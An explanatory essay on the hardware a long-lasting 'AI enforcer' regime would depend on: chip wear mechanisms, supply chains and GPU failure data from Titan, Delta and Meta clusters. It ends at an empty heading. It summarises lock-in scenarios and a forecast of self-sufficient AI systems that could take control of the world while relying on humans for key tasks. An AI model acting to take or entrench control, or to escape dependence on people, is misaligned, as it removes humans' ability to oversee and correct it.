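# Hardware wear, chip supply and maintenance: what a long-running AI system depends on

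## What must keep working for an AI system to run for generations?

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or a group of them, that upholds a regime's founding rules over a very long time. None exists yet, but writers on the long-term future discuss the idea because it could lead to lock-in, where a state of affairs such as one regime's rule stays fixed for centuries or far longer. Human regimes change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. Software does not age and can be copied exactly, but the chips that run it wear out, as do the buildings, cooling plant and power lines around them. A regime that relies on an AI enforcer therefore also relies on whoever or whatever supplies the replacements.

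### The lock-in claim

The fullest argument that such a regime could last comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, they argue, people could record a detailed set of values without losing any information and build institutions that competently pursue those values. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to do it. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could manage that by giving up growth and new technology. They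 are less certain that an AI's values would never drift.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a regime that dominates the world might make its constitution permanent. It would build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would give that AGI real power, either by letting it run the country or by designing every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would also store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves, in several places. Later it could reload the original AGI to check whether the versions in use, which have kept learning, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

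Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss the physical side of their argument only briefly. For small hardware errors, they rely on error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping many copies and trusting the majority. For larger accidents, such as an earthquake under a data centre, they propose keeping all the relevant information in many distant locations and "replacing one at a time when something happens to it". Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy all of it. They argue that the institution could likewise spread its AI systems, and all the resources it needs to recover, across the Earth.

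Replacing a site requires someone or something to make new machines. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that loyal AGIs would produce the energy and materials the institution needs, because humans can already do that work on a large scale and AGI by definition matches humans at every task. Their conclusion follows from that definition, but they don't address how a regime would fare with AI that can watch a population and command a police force but cannot run a chip factory. There is no obvious reason why both abilities should arrive together. On maintenance, MacAskill says only that digital beings could persist indefinitely "given proper maintenance".

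A society that gives up technological progress still has to manufacture computers to replace the ones that wear out. If its computers last ten years on average, it would have to build the whole stock about 100,000 times over a million years of rule.

### A goal on record and the capacity to enforce it

Preserving an AI system's information does not preserve the machinery needed to act on it. If a regime stored its AI enforcer's weights in twenty vaults and then its last working computers failed, its founding goals would survive, but nothing would enforce them. The case for extreme stability is therefore much stronger for the information than for the machinery.

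Good error-correcting codes protect stored data with a modest amount of extra storage, but computations are harder to protect. The simplest method that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is to run each part of a computation several times on different pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. This improves accuracy but requires more machines, which also wear out.

An AI enforcer could be restarted after fifty years if the storage medium had preserved its weights and someone had suitable machines to run them. But a regime that could not watch or police anybody for that long may well have no one left who wants to restart it.

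### The chain of dependence

An AI system depends first on its model, meaning the weights and the software that runs them. Running a large model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which is done on chips built for the purpose, called accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists three things that go into a frontier accelerator. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacks of memory chips mounted next to the logic so that data reaches it quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two into a single unit.

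An accelerator needs ordinary processors, storage and network equipment around it in a server, and large numbers of servers fill a data centre. Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment and put its cost at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price of the equipment spread over its working life. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. These lifespans come from accounting practice and industry estimates, and a chip may well keep working after its owner has written it off. Still, replacement is a dominant expense even for a company planning only a few years ahead.

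Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling as well as power. In Epoch's model, cooling and other overheads add 14% to the computers' electricity use, and all the electricity comes from the public grid through substations.

New chips are made in a factory called a fab, on thin silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of chip-making technology is called a process node, and a smaller number means finer features. The main accelerators of 2025 came from the leading-edge nodes, at 3 to 5 nanometres. Fabs also still use older, mature nodes for products that don't need the finest features. Epoch AI estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, accounts for roughly 90% of the world's advanced-node production. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI counts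 only three major suppliers.

Fabs depend on other firms for tools and materials. They print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines built by the Dutch company ASML, and the silicon in their wafers comes from high-purity quartz from specialised mines.

People work at every one of these links. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-testing organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how many of those people AI could do without. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and the textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers have knowledge about particular machines that is hard to write down.

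Some losses would stop an AI system much sooner than others. A data centre that loses its power supply stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out. If every chip fab closed, the accelerators already in service would keep running, and the system would lose capacity only as they failed and couldn't be replaced.

### Failure rates and the bathtub curve

How long a regime could manage without new chips depends on how its existing ones fail. Engineers describe this with the failure rate, or hazard rate, which is the chance that a part still working at a given age fails in the next unit of time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the mathematics in a handbook chapter, NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*. In symbols,

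h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

where F(t) is the fraction of the original parts that have failed by age t, and f(t) is the speed at which that fraction is growing. Dividing by 1 − F(t) restricts the count to the survivors. Say that 950 chips from a batch of 1,000 are still working at the start of their thirteenth month, and that two fail during it. The month has 720 hours, so the failure rate at that age is 2 / (950 × 720), or about three failures per million chip-hours.

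For most products, a graph of failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls over the first weeks or months. IEEE's *Early Life* attributes these first failures in electronics to defects from manufacturing, assembly or handling that appear only under the stress of use. The rate then stays flat for a long period, when failures happen more or less at random because of external stresses and unexpected events. Finally, it climbs again as the materials degrade, in the phase called wear-out.

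Mean time to failure is the average time a part works before it fails. When the failure rate is constant, it equals one divided by that rate. At the rate worked out above, it is about 340,000 hours, or 39 years, but planning on 39 years of service would be a mistake. Even if the rate stayed constant for that long, about 63% of the chips would have failed by then. If the chips began to wear out at the age of ten, most could fail well before the 39 years estimated from their second year.

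One formula, the Weibull distribution, can represent each part of the bathtub:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^γ)

Here α sets the time scale and γ the shape. The failure rate falls with age when γ is below 1, stays constant when γ equals 1, and rises when γ is above 1. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with γ = 1.5 and α = 8,000 hours, used for 800 hours a year. About 30% of the pumps fail within five years. Extending the calculation gives 63% after ten years and 94% after twenty.

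According to Texas Instruments' guide *Reliability terminology*, manufacturers rarely have enough failure data to fit a chip's failure-rate curve properly, so they estimate it with models instead. NIST calls this the paradox of reliability analysis, because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to prove its reliability. A test in which five units out of ten fail is more informative than one in which two out of a thousand do. For a new accelerator, the final rise is the least certain part of the curve because nobody has run one long enough to see it. A regime that had lost its suppliers would need to know that part most.

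### Supply continues, is cut, or is automated

Reliability engineers distinguish between a machine that can be restored with new parts, which NIST calls a repairable system, and a stock of parts that nobody can replenish. The stock is a non-repairable population, which shrinks until every part has failed. An AI enforcer's hardware could be either, depending on where its parts come from.

If people go on making chips and supplying power much as they do today, the hardware as a whole has no fixed lifespan, even though no single part lasts long. After a thousand years of rule, every accelerator might be less than ten years old. The regime depends on its suppliers keeping their skills and continuing to cooperate.

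If an embargo, a war, a strike or the loss of a skill cuts off the supply of new accelerators, the existing stock can only shrink. Keeping spares, running the machines less hard and reusing parts from broken ones can slow the decline. The regime has to find another source before too few accelerators are left to run the system.

Supply is automated when machines do the maintenance and manufacturing. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra proposes the full version of this as a milestone for forecasters. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to avoid powering down, they would have to operate swarms of robots that repair, and eventually replace, the power plants and buildings they depend on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build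 new data centres. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years.

An enforcer could fall somewhat short of Cotra's milestone and still keep working, because it only has to maintain itself and a regime has living people it can pay or compel. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead base their argument on automated supply, and they also expect automation to rid the regime of human supporters who might turn against it.

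An AI system could also depend on a mix of robots and people. Robots might run the power stations while people still make the chips in a fab, possibly in another country. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody can be sure how replaceable the few remaining humans are.

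## What wears out inside an AI chip?

A regime that lost its chip suppliers would have to rely on parts that slowly change with use. In an accelerator, these changes happen in the transistors, in the metal wires between them, and in the package that joins the silicon to a circuit board. A transistor is a switch with a terminal called the gate, which sits on a very thin layer of insulation. A voltage on the gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath, and the lowest gate voltage that turns the switch on is the threshold voltage.

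### Wires: electromigration

The current in a chip's wires is dense enough to move the metal, a process called electromigration. Electrons collide with the metal atoms and push some of them along, and a gap opens where more atoms leave than arrive. In aluminium wiring, according to Blish and Durrant's *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (2000), the gap grows until it blocks the wire, and the current has to detour through the thin supporting layers around the metal. Resistance rises until the circuit fails. The displaced atoms pile up elsewhere, and the pressure can crack the insulation and cause a short circuit. Copper has replaced aluminium in finer chips, but electromigration occurs in copper too.

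Engineers estimate a wire's life with Black's equation:

MTTF = A j^(−n) exp(Ea / kT)

MTTF is the mean time to failure. The current density j is the current divided by the wire's cross-section. The exponent n, which comes from experiments, sets how strongly current density affects the MTTF. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to break loose and move, in electronvolts (eV). T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and A is a constant that depends on the metal and the shape of the wire. For copper, *EDR-4704A*, a testing guide from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, gives an n of 1 to 2 and an Ea of 0.8 to 1.0 eV.

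Short wires can avoid electromigration because the atoms that pile up at one end create pressure that stops more atoms from moving there. By Blish and Durrant's figures, an aluminium wire 60 micrometres long is safe at current densities below about a million amperes per square centimetre.

Nobody needs to know A to compare two ways of running the same chip, because it cancels out. For a change in temperature alone, the comparison gives the Arrhenius acceleration factor:

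AF = exp[(Ea / k) (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is the part's lifetime at the cooler temperature T₁ divided by its lifetime at the hotter T₂. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a common general-purpose value, cooling a chip from 85 °C (358 K) to 65 °C (338 K) gives an AF of about 3.8. Halving the current density with n = 2 gives another factor of 4, so the two changes together make the wire last about 15 times as long.

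Engineers call this derating, which means running a part below its rated limits so that it lasts longer. The size of the gain is uncertain. With JEITA's ranges for copper, the same two changes could multiply the wire's life by 9 to 27. The calculation also covers only one way a chip can fail.

### Transistors: slow drift and sudden breakdown

Bias temperature instability (BTI) begins when a voltage stays on a transistor's gate. Weak chemical bonds break where the silicon meets the insulation, and electric charge gets stuck there. This makes the most affected transistors harder to turn on. Some of the charge escapes once the voltage is removed, so the transistor partly recovers. JEITA notes that the damage usually grows with the fourth or fifth root of time. If it grows with the fourth root, the damage after sixteen years is twice the damage after one year.

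Hot-carrier injection happens while a transistor is switching. A strong electric field accelerates some of the charges until they have enough energy to enter the insulation and damage it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, treat this damage as permanent, unlike the damage from bias temperature instability (BTI).

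Both processes slow the transistor down. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical rise in threshold voltage at about 50 millivolts after ten years, which it treats as the end of the transistor's life. The delay is roughly proportional to 1 / (supply voltage − threshold voltage), so the same rise slows a transistor more at a low supply voltage. If the threshold starts at 0.3 volts, a 50-millivolt rise slows a transistor by 11% on a 0.8-volt supply and by 20% on a 0.6-volt supply. Lowering the voltage to slow ageing therefore also means running the chip's clock more slowly.

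Every signal in a chip has to arrive before the next clock tick, and designers leave some spare time to allow for ageing. Once ageing has used up that time, signals arrive late and the chip can give wrong answers while still seeming to work. Engineers call these errors silent data corruption if nothing flags them.

Raising the supply voltage can compensate as a chip slows with age, but it also speeds up the ageing. Xie and colleagues simulated ten years of ageing in an accelerator circuit at the 14-nanometre node. In one of the two types of transistor, the threshold voltage drifted by 73 millivolts at a constant supply voltage and by 105 millivolts when the supply voltage rose to compensate. They propose leaving some timing errors uncorrected, since neural networks tolerate small numerical mistakes. When they let a language model lose up to 0.5% of its accuracy, the drift fell by as much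 as 31% in one type and 46% in the other, compared with correcting every error.

That tolerance has limits. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an image classifier built entirely in hardware and found that fairly mild ageing caused a 50% drop in its accuracy at 0.6 volts. Xie and colleagues avoid this by keeping the error rate below what each part of the model can tolerate, which requires sensors and careful measurement. An AI enforcer on old chips would need similar checks, or its judgements could get worse before any of its machines stopped.

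The gate insulation can also fail outright. Under a constant electric field, damage builds up until a conducting path forms through the layer and short-circuits it, a process called time-dependent dielectric breakdown. Higher voltage strengthens the field, and with the typical values in Blish and Durrant's model, each extra megavolt per centimetre cuts the insulation's life to about a twentieth. They intended the model for layers thicker than about 4 nanometres, and JEITA lists other formulas for the thinner layers in newer chips.

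### Packages: fatigue and corrosion

Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm up. Each time a chip heats and cools, the solder joints between them bend slightly, and after enough cycles they crack. The connection may fail only at some temperatures at first, and then for good. The Coffin-Manson law, in the form that engineers use for temperature cycles, estimates how many cycles a joint survives:

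N = C (ΔT − ΔT₀)^(−q)

N is the number of cycles to failure, C is a constant for the material, and ΔT is the temperature swing in each cycle. ΔT₀ is the part of the swing that the material absorbs by stretching and springing back, which engineers often leave out because it is small. Blish and Durrant give the exponent q as 1 to 3 for solder, 3 to 5 for hard alloys and 6 to 9 for brittle materials such as silicon. With q = 2, a joint lasts four times as many cycles with 30-degree swings as with 60-degree swings.

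Corrosion needs moisture, a contaminant such as chloride, and usually a voltage. The moisture and contaminant form an electrolyte, which eats away metal or lets current leak between neighbouring conductors. Pecht (1993), in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, a report for the US Army, notes that heat from a working chip partly protects it by driving off moisture. Air at 50% relative humidity in a 20 °C room falls to about 10% next to a chip at 50 °C. Blish and Durrant's figures for aluminium imply that a chip at room temperature with its voltage on corrodes about five times as fast as the warm one, even though heat speeds up the reaction.

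### Steady load and stop-start load

An accelerator that works around the clock stays hot and dry. Its wires and transistors age quickly, but its solder joints hardly move. Frequent stops let the transistors recover and the metal cool, but the joints bend at every restart and moisture can get back in.

Suppose a chip runs at 85 °C and idles at 45 °C. If it works for one twelve-hour stretch a day, the Arrhenius factor at 0.7 eV implies that heat-driven wear takes nearly twice as long as under continuous work, and the joints go through 365 temperature cycles a year. If it instead alternates ten minutes of work with ten of rest, heat-driven wear slows by the same amount, but the joints go through about 26,000 cycles a year. Swings that fast are realistic for a processor. *GreenDynaMix* (Lin, Griperay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a desktop graphics card went from idle to its full working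 temperature within 160 seconds of starting a language model.

The best schedule for a chip therefore depends on which part is closest to failing. Switching accelerators off every night to preserve them might just replace wear in the silicon with wear in the solder.

### Why newer chips have less margin

Halving a wire's width and height while keeping the current the same would quadruple the current density. With n = 2, the wire would last a sixteenth as long. Smaller transistors need less current, which reduces the effect. But *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of design techniques, names thinner wires and higher current densities as reasons electromigration is especially serious in modern chips.

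Transistors have a similar problem. Sarmadi and colleagues note that electric fields have become stronger with each generation, which makes transistors faster but also damages them more. The main form of BTI becomes critical below the 90-nanometre node, according to Vora's 2025 University of Maryland thesis, *Comparison of Effects of Process Technology-Derived Input Parameters of Die-Level Failure Models*. The leading accelerators of 2025 were made on nodes far below that. Designers could add a larger safety margin, but buyers pay for speed, and the margin would make the chip slower from its first day.

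Smaller transistors also heat up faster because they have less mass and fewer paths for heat to escape, according to *ETCInfer* (2026), a paper on scheduling language models in data centres. Some parts of a chip also get hotter than others. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) describes differences of 10 to 15 °C across one chip as common. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the hot side would age about twice as fast as the cool side. Signals designed to stay in step can then drift apart, so that some arrive too late and others change too soon.

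High-bandwidth memory is built from stacked chips, so heat from the lower chips has to pass through the ones above to reach the cooler, and each layer adds joints that can crack. This reasoning is based on the package's structure and doesn't provide an estimate of how long a stack lasts. The power involved is still growing. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (2026) concerns stacked chips that need several kilowatts. Since the memory and the logic share a package, the failure of one stack can mean replacing the whole accelerator.

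### Heat from running language models

A language model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has almost no idle time between pieces. Lin and colleagues found that two language models heated a desktop card to 70–75 °C, while the same card levelled off near 50 °C when running a 3D game or an object-detection program. They calculated from these temperatures that language models age the card four to six times as fast as the other programs.

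The researchers calculated the ageing from the temperatures rather than observing it. They used the Arrhenius formula with a single activation energy of 0.7 eV, so the result leaves out voltage, current and the strain of repeated heating. Cooling also makes a large difference. In a separate test, a data-centre card averaged only 46 °C while the desktop card averaged 60 °C. Both were running a small model for one user, which is probably lighter work than chips do in a busy data centre. Slowing the data-centre card's clock cooled it by another 4 °C and cut the calculated ageing by 29%. The researchers recovered most of the lost speed by doing some of the arithmetic less precisely, which made the model's predictions slightly worse.

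Small devices have less room for cooling. *ThermE* (2026) ran a language model for 150 minutes on an edge chip, the kind used in equipment outside data centres. The chip reached about 98 °C before its built-in protection slowed it down. Its ordinary processor and graphics processor shared cooling and heated up almost equally. If a regime put its AI enforcer into cameras, vehicles and police robots, those chips could well wear out before the ones in its data centres.

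### Can one activation energy describe a whole chip?

Pecht objected to the kind of calculation that Lin and colleagues make. A chip can fail in many ways, and each responds to temperature differently. In Pecht's survey, published activation energies for electromigration alone ranged from 0.24 to more than 2.5 eV, depending on the metal and its grain. The value for hot-carrier damage was slightly negative, which means cooling makes the damage worse. An engineer who assumes 0.7 eV for everything could spend money on cooling and get a less reliable machine. Pecht blamed the habit partly on the US military's reliability handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. According to the National Academies' *Appendix D*, an early revision of that handbook left out models of the physical causes of failure after critics had dismissed them as too complex and unrealistic.

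The industry treats each mechanism separately and adds up the failure rates. *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2011), published by JEDEC, the main standards body for chips, calls this the sum-of-the-failure-rates method. For example, a chip at 85 °C might have a failure rate of 100 per billion hours, half from a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and half from hot carriers at −0.15 eV. Cooling it to 65 °C cuts the first half to 13 and raises the other to 67, for a total of 80. Applying the first mechanism's reduction factor of 3.8 to the whole chip would have predicted 26.

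Even the negative value may not hold for today's chips. Blish and Durrant mention reports that the effect of temperature on hot carriers reverses below 2.5 volts, and accelerators run at around one volt or less.

Adding the rates resolves Pecht's complaint about temperature, provided that someone has measured each mechanism on the right kind of chip. It doesn't account for wear-out because, as Vora points out, manufacturers' published failure rates assume a constant rate. One can also add rates that rise over time, but only if one knows how each of them rises, and datasheets rarely include that information.

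### What accelerated tests cannot show about decades of use

Manufacturers can't test a chip for thirty years before selling it. Vigrass's *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates* describes the traditional method, which is to run a random sample hot, count the failures and use a statistical model to estimate the failure rate in normal use. A typical test lasts 1,000 hours. At 125 °C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, that corresponds to about 4.3 years at 65 °C. A test that looks identical would cover only a year and a half if the true activation energy were 0.5 eV, or twelve years if it were 0.9 eV.

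Testing chips at even higher temperatures saves time but may change what fails. JEITA warns that excessive stress causes failures that would never occur in normal use. A hot test can also miss failures that matter later, since it dries out the moisture that corrosion needs and may suppress hot-carrier damage. Pecht found too few electromigration tests below 125 °C and argued that results from 150 °C or more do not carry over accurately to lower temperatures, because the physics is different. JEITA describes two competing formulas for how long the gate insulation lasts, one of which predicts longer lives. Engineers have used both because nobody has settled which mechanism makes the insulation fail.

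A sample is also a better guide to the typical chip than to the early failures. Blish and Durrant give an example in which half the parts last 100 years. With the narrow spread of lifetimes that is usual for wear-out, about 0.1% fail within 12.5 years and 16% within 50. With the same median but the wider spread they consider typical of manufacturing defects, 0.1% would fail within just over a year and 16% within 22 years.

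Longer tests would help, but manufacturers have little reason to run them. JEITA considers a test long enough once it shows that wear-out will not begin during the product's planned use, and sees no point in making it two or three times longer. A regime that wanted to know whether its accelerators could last forty years would have to pay for the tests itself, while it could still buy chips to destroy in them. At 125 °C, a test equivalent to forty years of use would take about thirteen months if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, and three years if it is 0.5 eV.

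## How often do AI chips fail in practice, and how long do they last?

Manufacturers' tests are too short to show how chips fail over years of service, so the evidence has to come from machines in use. Researchers have studied one such machine, the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in unusual detail. Titan ran from late 2012 to August 2019 and got most of its computing power from 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, one in each server. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analyses over 100,000 GPU-years of its operation, where a GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year. While Titan was in service, its GPUs needed three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

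### Titan and the faulty resistors

The last of these rounds began with a fault that nobody noticed for more than two years. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had expected about one failure a day and at first saw only one a week, equivalent to about 0.3% of the GPUs a year. Failures started to increase in July 2015, and at the peak in 2016 Titan was losing 12 servers a day, a rate that would have disabled 23% of its GPUs in a year.

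*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues) traces most of the failures to a resistor on the GPU card that could not withstand sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit permanently, though the GPU chip itself was sound. This happened even in idle GPUs, as long as current reached the resistor. Nvidia's analysis identified heat as the main contributor, so keeping the GPUs cooler would have helped.

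The laboratory had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017. It could not replace them all because Nvidia no longer made that model. Instead, Nvidia used the cards' age, position and heat exposure to predict which would fail next, and its predictions were over 90% accurate at their peak. More cards, either found or newly manufactured, brought the number replaced to 9,500 by July.

About 9,200 old GPUs stayed in the machine. Zimmer and colleagues estimated that five of them failed each day, compared with one a day among the 9,500 replacements. At those rates, a job using 4,000 GPUs would be hit by a failure about every 11 hours on old ones and every 57 hours on new ones. The laboratory therefore changed its scheduling software so that the largest jobs tended to get the newer GPUs. A regime that was short of chips could likewise protect its AI enforcer by running it on the newer ones. But it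 would have no manufacturer to supply 9,500 replacements or identify GPUs that were about to fail, and a fault shared by a whole batch can show up after production has ended.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examined the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed. In 3,093 cases the sign was a memory error too large for the GPU to correct, and in 1,127 the server lost contact with the GPU. Many failures came at an age of about three and a half years, and the memory errors had a second, later peak. The rest of the GPUs had not failed when their records ended. The laboratory deliberately removed the GPUs most likely to fail, so more than 22% would have failed if it had left them all in place. More than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan's 18,688 positions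 over its lifetime, and few of those installed from 2016 onwards failed.

A GPU's position in the cabinet strongly affected how long it lasted. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) explains that each of Titan's 200 cabinets held three cages of servers stacked above a cooling unit, so the air was warmest at the top. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs in the top cage were less likely to survive than those in the bottom one. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke estimated from the published survival curves that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. He put six-year survival at more than 90% in the lowest positions of that cage, but only a little over 60% in the highest.

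### Delta: thousands of errors and six replacements

Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois, has newer GPUs, including two models that AI companies have used heavily, Nvidia's A100 and H100. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. They also simulated larger jobs and estimated that operators would need 5 to 20% more GPUs than a job uses to cover for those out of service.

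The group's later version, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. It calculates availability from the mean time to failure (MTTF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

An A100 server ran for an average of 154 hours between critical errors and then spent 0.88 hours out of service, so it was available 99.4% of the time. The H100 servers had errors about half as often, every 292 hours, but took 2.2 hours to recover, so their availability was almost the same, at 99.3%. In a simulated month-long job that needed all 608 H100s, the operators would have to keep 31 spares, or 5%. If recovery took five minutes instead, 2% would be enough.

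Very few of these errors destroyed a GPU. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four cards. The H100s had 1,821, and the operators replaced two. More than half of the A100 errors came from the unit that manages access to memory, and faulty software can also trigger these errors. Many of the others cleared after someone reset the GPU or restarted the server. The replacement rate was about 0.4% a year for the A100s (4 in 1,099 GPU-years) and 0.8% for the H100s (2 in 243). Two replacements are too few to show that the H100 is less reliable.

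Delta's GPUs also ran under easy conditions. Water cooling kept their average temperature at or below 40 °C, far cooler than the desktop card in Lin and colleagues' tests, and they were busy only about half the time. The figures exclude the initial testing period, when the operators replaced weak hardware and errors were almost ten times as frequent. After that, the failure rate showed no clear trend. This pattern matches the start and the flat middle of the bathtub curve, with no sign of wear-out in two and a half years.

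The weak point of the H100s was their memory. Each one had an uncorrectable memory error about once in ten years of operation, compared with once in 32 years for an A100. Most of the difference comes from the amount of memory, 96 gigabytes against 40, but the H100 also did about 25% worse per gigabyte. When a row of memory cells goes bad, the GPU can switch to a spare row, but both models have a limit of 512 replacements. Early memory faults can therefore go unnoticed for years, while each repair leaves fewer spare rows. This repair failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s, which were observed for much longer. The operators replaced two H100s, both of which had memory errors that the GPU could not repair.

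### Meta and the 9% figure

Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3 language model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a smaller cluster, recounts that the training suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. According to the technology journalist Anton Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of them, and faults in the high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Shilov concludes that about 9% of such GPUs would fail each year. The calculation is:

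(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 0.091

Shilov then multiplies the annual rate by three to get 27% over three years. Compounding it gives 25%, because a GPU that fails in the first year cannot fail again in the third.

More seriously, the calculation counts every interruption as a dead GPU. In this kind of training, the GPUs have to exchange results after every step, so a fault in any one of them stops them all. The fault may be a bad memory row or an unresponsive processor, and the card may work again after a reset. One card may also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. On Delta, critical errors on the A100s outnumbered replacements by about 3,700 to one. The gap would be smaller for Meta, whose figures include only faults that stopped a job, but the share of GPUs that died was probably well below 9% a year.

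Meta's later results are better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. High-bandwidth memory caused 22.9% of them, the GPU's computing circuits 7.4% and its on-chip memory 1.2%, a total of 31.5%. If each server holds eight GPUs, the rate for one GPU is:

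2.3 / 8,000 × 365 × 0.315 = 0.033

That is about 3% a year. The two figures do not cover quite the same faults, because the 2026 count puts some GPU problems in a separate category for devices on the server's internal data connections. Adding that whole category raises the rate to 5%, still well below 9%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to fixes for particular faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. An operator with plenty of spares can follow that policy, but a regime without a supplier would have to decide whether to keep using unreliable GPUs it could not replace.

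Removing a few servers can greatly reduce interruptions. Lablup's cluster had 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs in 63 servers. Over 73 days, three of those servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, in some cases because it had slowed down rather than stopped. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing of major GPU failures in a cluster of several thousand was close to random. Even so, the 5% of servers ranked riskiest from their past failures had 64% of the later failures. Interruption counts for a whole fleet therefore make most of its servers look less reliable than they are.

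A given failure rate disrupts large training jobs most. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs and the restart time at up to 10 minutes, so the GPUs would do useful work only 44% of the time. Scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job gives a failure every 50 minutes, so the larger cluster must have been less reliable per GPU, or the researchers counted failures differently. The researchers raised the useful share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups and restarting only the group with the fault. Failures disrupt the running of a finished model much less, because each copy needs far fewer GPUs and a fault in one copy doesn't stop the others. An AI enforcer that only applied its rules could therefore tolerate failure rates that would make it very hard to train a successor.

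### Silent data corruption

Unlike the faults described so far, silent data corruption neither stops anything nor records an error. Salpekar and colleagues put 37 (5.5%) of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job into a category that combines silent corruption with other numerical faults. All 37 came from seven servers, roughly one in 600 of those in the job. Finding the cause took several hours to several days each time. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine handled that part of the model.

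The engineers also built a test for suspect servers that runs the same training steps several times, with the same data and with settings that remove random variation. A healthy server produces identical results every time, so any difference exposes a fault. The 37 cases probably undercount the corruption, since the engineers would have had no reason to look for small errors that never disturbed the training.

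This kind of fault weakens the argument that a regime can preserve its AI enforcer perfectly by copying it. Error correction protects stored data, but here the chip has already produced the wrong number before the system stores it. If the enforcer never changed, the regime could restore it from an original copy. But MacAskill's version keeps learning, so just comparing it with the original wouldn't distinguish what it had learned from errors caused by a faulty chip. The regime would have to repeat the calculations on other machines, or test the enforcer's behaviour often enough to catch the damage.

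### The claim of three years at most

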